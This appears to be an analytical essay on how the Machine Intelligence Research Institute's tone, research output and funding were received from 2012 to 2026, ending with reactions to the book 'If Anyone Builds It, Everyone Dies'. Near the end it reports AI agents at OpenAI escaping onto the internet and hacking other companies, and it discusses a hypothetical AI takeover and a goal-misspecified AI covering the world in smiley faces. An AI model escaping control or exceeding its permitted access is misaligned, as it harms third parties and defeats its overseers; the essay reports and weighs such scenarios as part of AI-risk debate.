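The mathematics began with an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers met for a week and found a partial way around a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had proved that a formal language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group showed that a system can come very close to doing this if it assigns probabilities to sentences instead of labeling them true or false.

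MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, which Muehlhauser reviewed in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The first lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five could stay throughout. One problem they worked on concerned an AI that rewrites its own code. Such an AI might want proof that its new version is safe, but a result called Löb's theorem prevents it from fully trusting proofs made by a system as strong as itself. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had between 8 and 13 participants. The July workshop made less progress per day than the April one, and the December workshop led to seven technical reports.

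Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous thirteen years combined. The earlier output was small, as he counted only three "somewhat technical" papers from that period, along with some non-technical and philosophical work. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years if unpublished work counted, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

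The record on peer review is weaker. In May 2012 Muehlhauser expected more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all earlier years combined, and he had a dozen papers in development, with remote collaborators putting in most of the hours. MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) lists twelve papers and chapters on strategy and exposition. MIRI published four itself. Another four were intended for journals, and two of those were still awaiting a decision. The remaining four were chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book, all written in 2011 and 2012, and one was a shortened version of an older essay by Yudkowsky.

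The institute had also hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to explain timeless decision theory in a leading philosophy journal. Muehlhauser's lists for 2013 include no such article. So MIRI did much more of what Shmi had asked for, but referees still reviewed only part of that work.

The evidence on tone is mixed. Muehlhauser's writing about the institute became noticeably humbler, as his replies to Karnofsky show. But he also talked to the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with, who had looked at its technical work. Perhaps their most common complaint was that this work was not formal enough, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

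MIRI made the least progress with senior people. Almost all of the 35 researchers who attended the 2013 workshops were under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, and only three held faculty posts. MIRI had four researchers in September 2011, but at the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff. Muehlhauser defended this balance, arguing that administrators are easier to find and spare researchers from paperwork. He expected to hire two workshop participants in early 2014.

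MIRI found able young people through the workshops. Nate Soares worked through several textbooks on MIRI's recommended list, qualified for a workshop in 2013, and was MIRI's executive director by the summer of 2015.

Muehlhauser had turned down a suggestion from Karnofsky that was similar to the idea of winning credibility on an unrelated problem. He said commercially useful inventions would generally distract the institute from its mission.

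### What technical outsiders still doubted

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two technically trained outsiders. The outsiders were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 review. MIRI (2014) announced the discussion on its blog the following January.

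Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* begins with Karnofsky admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and that he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" on the problem. Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified, saying that people have different skills and that mathematicians might not have the best ones for AI safety. He also doubted that AI researchers accepted the importance of MIRI's favorite topic, systems that reason about themselves, or that safety had to be built in from the start.

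Most of the argument was about whether testing could make an AI safe. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy, at first only by making them smile. This works 10,000 times, but once the AI is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the world in tiny smiley faces. Past tests did not reveal the danger because the situation had changed. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei found it odd that a system with such a detailed understanding of people would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference perfectly well and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal.

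That reply answers the objection as stated, since knowing what people want is different from wanting it, but it doesn't settle what MIRI should work on. Steinhardt expected ordinary AI research to produce better ways of specifying goals, because companies would need them. Karnofsky thought researchers would do better to tackle the philosophical problems later, when they had more advanced AI to experiment on.

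The discussion also returned to tool AI. Yudkowsky said that a system with no goals at any level might be safe, but would take perhaps 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Amodei had followed the debate since before Karnofsky published, but said this was new to him. Seventeen months after Karnofsky published, he was still learning an important part of MIRI's position in conversation. Ben Goertzel had complained in 2010 that he had to reconstruct the institute's argument himself, and MIRI had only partly fixed that problem.

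None of these doubts was about MIRI's tone. People like Steinhardt and Amodei might have been more receptive if MIRI had spoken more modestly, but they already took it seriously enough to spend hours arguing with it and still disagreed.

### Did the changes improve MIRI's standing?

Donations and grants to MIRI rose by about 75% in 2013, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014), which warns that comparisons with earlier years are problematic because MIRI had changed so much. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reports that MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors that summer, the most it had ever raised in one drive and about two and a half times the total from the summer of 2011. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's tenure with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

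But interest in AI risk was also growing outside the institute. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI safe and beneficial. Both would have helped any organization in the field, however it behaved. In its review of 2014, MIRI described launching the field as a team effort with other groups.

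The book and the letter cannot explain the growth in 2013, which came before both, but they may well account for much of the 2015 record. MIRI also had some part in *Superintelligence*, since its staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts.

One donor's account doesn't fit either explanation very well. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), the anonymous donor says the decision to give depended heavily on MIRI's connection with LessWrong. The donor looked at MIRI's papers mostly as a check, after already being persuaded by LessWrong. This is only one donor, but it suggests that the community Yudkowsky had built was still bringing in money, despite complaints about his manner, while MIRI tried to win over academics.

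MIRI could not have separated these causes itself. At the end of 2013, it acknowledged in *2013 in Review* (2013) that it had not yet found numbers that adequately tracked what it cared about. The management repairs and narrower focus probably explain some of the early growth in donations. The case that they also raised MIRI's standing among academics is much weaker, because that improvement is hard to separate from the attention Bostrom and the open letter brought to the whole field.

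## MIRI's public manner from 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving MIRI for a research job at GiveWell, whose co-director had thoroughly criticized the institute three years before. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he wrote that he was proud of what the team had done and would keep supporting MIRI with money and as "a close advisor". According to the Alignment Forum's page on Muehlhauser, he later led grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell.

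Nate Soares succeeded him in June. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares wrote that MIRI had "improved greatly" under Muehlhauser. In a public Q&A that month, Soares said the biggest change would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". His measures of success included papers in prestigious journals, and he would usually respond to researchers who disagreed by publishing and going to conferences. He acknowledged that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes", citing Karnofsky's review. One lesson Muehlhauser had tried to pass on was to rely less on your own models and more on the advice of people who have done something similar.

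### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined whether MIRI's technical work deserved more respect than the institute had gained through its manner. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, including Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, reviewed the results that had been written up, with help from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

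Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work, on the whole, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor might produce in one to three years. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. That doubt looks stronger now because companies build today's leading systems with deep learning.

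MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the work was good. They were unimpressed. But if MIRI was also right that the quality of the work would make no difference, the review could not have shown outsiders much about MIRI's progress, and MIRI had no better test to offer them.

Open Philanthropy also criticized MIRI's manner, writing that it "often communicates in relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. It also saw potential for more such harm. The mathematics student of 2010 had predicted the same harm based on a few acquaintances. Open Philanthropy gave no examples or numbers, but it was trying to build the field and had good reason to find out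 why researchers stayed away.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. One reason was that few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, so the reviewers might be wrong. Another was that MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Part of the money was also to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky as the people behind these judgments, and its account does not mention Muehlhauser.

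A year later the funder raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives the main reason as a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Most of the funder's technical advisers still disagreed with the reviewer. The funder had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

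So new formal mathematics, the remedy that one commenter had ranked first in 2012, did persuade MIRI's most important funder. One expert's support was enough because Open Philanthropy wanted a reasonable chance that the research was extremely valuable and did not need a consensus. Its explanation gives no sign that MIRI had become more diplomatic.

### Research that outsiders could not see

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research to itself by default. The year before, it had begun a program that involved writing software to test its ideas about how reasoning systems work. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares, whose name is on the post, said he was not putting much time into writing papers.

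The main worry was that a better understanding of intelligence could help other people build dangerous AI sooner. In his 2015 Q&A, Soares said that a good theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics would probably bring advanced AI closer, but he preferred ten years with solid foundations to twenty years of hacks with patches added at the end. By 2018 MIRI had become more cautious about what it released. It also thought that haste was essential, which made the hours spent on a paper seem harder to justify, as they had to Muehlhauser in 2011.

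The readers of 2012 had asked for publications so that outsiders could check the institute's opinion of its own work. The new secrecy policy took away much of what they could have checked, though secrecy makes sense if the research is powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI's Soares guessed that most outsiders would consider the research academically interesting at best, and wrote that for now its value would have to be shown mostly through abstract arguments.

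MIRI's own hopes were high. "None of us expect this research to die soon", Soares wrote. Two years later, in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, he reported that the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. Few organizations describe their own central project so plainly. Still, the earlier forecast was wrong about a subject that MIRI's staff knew better than anyone, and outsiders had no way to challenge it at the time.

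Major donors kept funding MIRI despite its secrecy. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy granted it $2,652,500 over two years, followed by $7,703,750, its largest grant to MIRI. A committee handled both grants. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million. According to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update*, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and held no formal fundraiser after 2019, partly because of major support in 2020 and 2021. Even the lowest figure was more than ten times what it spent in 2011. Most of these donors already knew MIRI well, so their support is weak evidence of how it looked to strangers.

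### Self-praise and overconfidence

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but in it he argued that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals safe, or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable".

People often confuse the complaint that "Death with Dignity" provoked in 2022 with the one from 2012. Readers in 2012 mostly objected to self-praise, meaning claims about how clever or important the speaker is, while the 2022 complaint was about overconfidence, meaning forecasts more certain than the evidence allows. The post contains a great deal of overconfidence but hardly any self-praise, since Yudkowsky says in it that the project he has given his adult life to will fail.

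That summer a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, argued that readers should not give Yudkowsky's risk estimates unusual weight. The critic said that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. In his late teens and early twenties, he had thought that nanotechnology, building machines at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within a decade or so, which the critic found strikingly similar to what he was now predicting about AI. The critic added that being early to an important idea does not make someone a reliable judge of how likely it is, and that pioneers may become attached to their theories.

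The critic later conceded that the examples were the first that came to mind, that one of them might not belong on the list, and that the post had not done enough to show how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserved.

The best reply came from a researcher who agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought the method was unfair. The researcher argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. Breaking new ground is different from forecasting next year's events, and "a mixed track record is the price of entry". On this view, people should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously, not to settle on exact probabilities. The critic answered that the community already took AI risk seriously, and that it now mattered a lot whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

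Both are right, but about different uses of an expert. Someone deciding in 2005 whether to think about AI risk at all would have done well to listen to Yudkowsky, even if his probability estimates were poor. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics needs good probability estimates, and Yudkowsky's record is a reason to be cautious about his.

More careful wording can remove self-praise, as XiXiDu and others had hoped in 2012, but it can't fix overconfidence, because a 99% forecast is just as confident when worded politely. The critic also recalled that the young Yudkowsky had talked about being the only person alive who could stop the disaster. Both complaints apply to that claim, since it is a forecast as well as a boast.

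### The case for bluntness

In March 2023 Yudkowsky took his warning to a mass audience in *Time*. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. The Decoder wrote in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* that such calls had made him "one of the most controversial figures" in debates about AI.

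MIRI as a whole also put policy and communications ahead of technical research, dropping its 2013 decision to leave outreach to others. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the "epistemic humility" it must have taken for a research institute to decide this, a compliment MIRI rarely received in 2012. According to MIRI, only Rob Bensinger and Gretta Duleba were on its communications team at the start of 2024.

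In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, and to build credibility and not lose it by being weird. MIRI refused, writing that these advisers tended to assume its staff were "country bumpkins" who did not know how politics worked. It said its staff had considered the alternatives and chosen this approach.

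It gave three reasons. First, plenty of other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Second, audiences could tell when someone was managing them. Third, the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would persuade anyone to adopt them.

The argument is strong if its premise is true, namely that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In that case only a worldwide halt would be enough, and no government would agree to one to solve a smaller problem. A campaign about deepfakes might lead to a law about deepfakes, but companies would keep racing to build superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to the book he later wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares adds that people who argue from their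 secondary worries tend to sound slightly off, because their reasons do not really support what they want. Listeners then conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He also thinks there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to this one.

Soares says politicians often respond well to direct warnings about AI. He describes a dinner where people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about an AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the officials who dine with Soares are presumably more open to the idea than most.

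MIRI accepted that the policy might lead people to discount it or stop inviting it to things, at least for a while. It did not expect to win over most recognized AI experts, but it still wanted to argue with very technical audiences because only they could hold it to a high standard. It called this "putting ourselves on trial". The friend who wrote to Muehlhauser in 2012 was describing the customs of mathematicians. Legislators have no taboo against sounding sure of yourself, so MIRI's manner might put them off less than it did mathematicians.

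MIRI also wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky, partly because he had limited time and energy, and said it might invest heavily in another spokesperson. Solvent had suggested in 2012 that Yudkowsky make the bold statements while everyone else sounded careful, but by 2024 everyone at MIRI was supposed to sound bold, and MIRI hoped Yudkowsky would do less of the talking.

Candor does not answer the critic of 2022, though, because MIRI can report its beliefs honestly and still hold them too firmly. In its longer public statement, *The Problem* (2024), MIRI is more cautious about dates than about outcomes. It would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and only "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. But if it arrives this decade, MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe.

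### The book and its reception

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI using anything like current methods, everyone will die. The book became a bestseller at once and drew endorsements from well outside MIRI's usual circle. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called it "clearly written and compelling". Fiona Hill, formerly of the US National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect".

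In his endorsement, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI center, was skeptical that AI was heading toward human extinction. He said his skepticism might be a failure of imagination and that the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. Endorsements are a poor measure of general opinion because publishers collect them to sell books, but Shanahan's shows that a reader can reject MIRI's certainty without being put off by the people who express it.

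In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, the policy writer Jakub Kraus (2025) found the prose persuasive but the confidence "premature". He cited Yudkowsky's remark to a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

Most of Kraus's review is about the book's argument. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Kraus replied that evolution had no engineer watching it who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He thought near-future AI might be capable enough to help with alignment and still safe enough to use. He also doubted that a hostile AI would win, because intelligence is not the same as power and other AI systems might oppose it. He considered the book's takeover story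 unrealistic, because the company in it does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague. He did not think the skeptics had won either, since even a small chance of extinction would be too high.

Other researchers also criticized the argument. The critiques that 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* recommends include a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, an essay by Joe Carlsmith on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, and one by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". None of the three is about how highly the authors think of themselves, and even the last title, which is the rudest, is a complaint about evidence.

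*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book's publication, lists Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among those who praised the book. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress that January. The piece also describes how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring and began hacking other companies in July, and how OpenAI did not admit this until the end of that month, and then only in part.

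That delay makes the careless company in the book look more realistic than Kraus had allowed. But people did find out, and he had expected visible trouble to bring a political response before superintelligence arrived. That September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, as fears grew of systems escaping human control. MIRI had been asking for a ban. It is hard to tell how much its bluntness contributed, because the incidents were frightening enough without it.

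In late 2026 the press was still interested in the people as well as the argument. In October, Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) led with the news that Soares, now MIRI's president, had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He thought AI could cause human extinction within the next decade. Giving up ten years of retirement savings is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. People who doubt his forecasts will not be reassured by the fact that he has already lived through a decade he did not save for.

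Academic hostility also continued. In *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should*, a November piece written for a North Carolina professors' group, the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project (2026) called the book "immensely frustrating" and reviewed one of Soares's videos instead. The writer objected first to the idea of general intelligence, which the writer considers an unrigorous fiction that survives largely because of the eugenics movement. Soares would have faced this objection even if he had been more modest.
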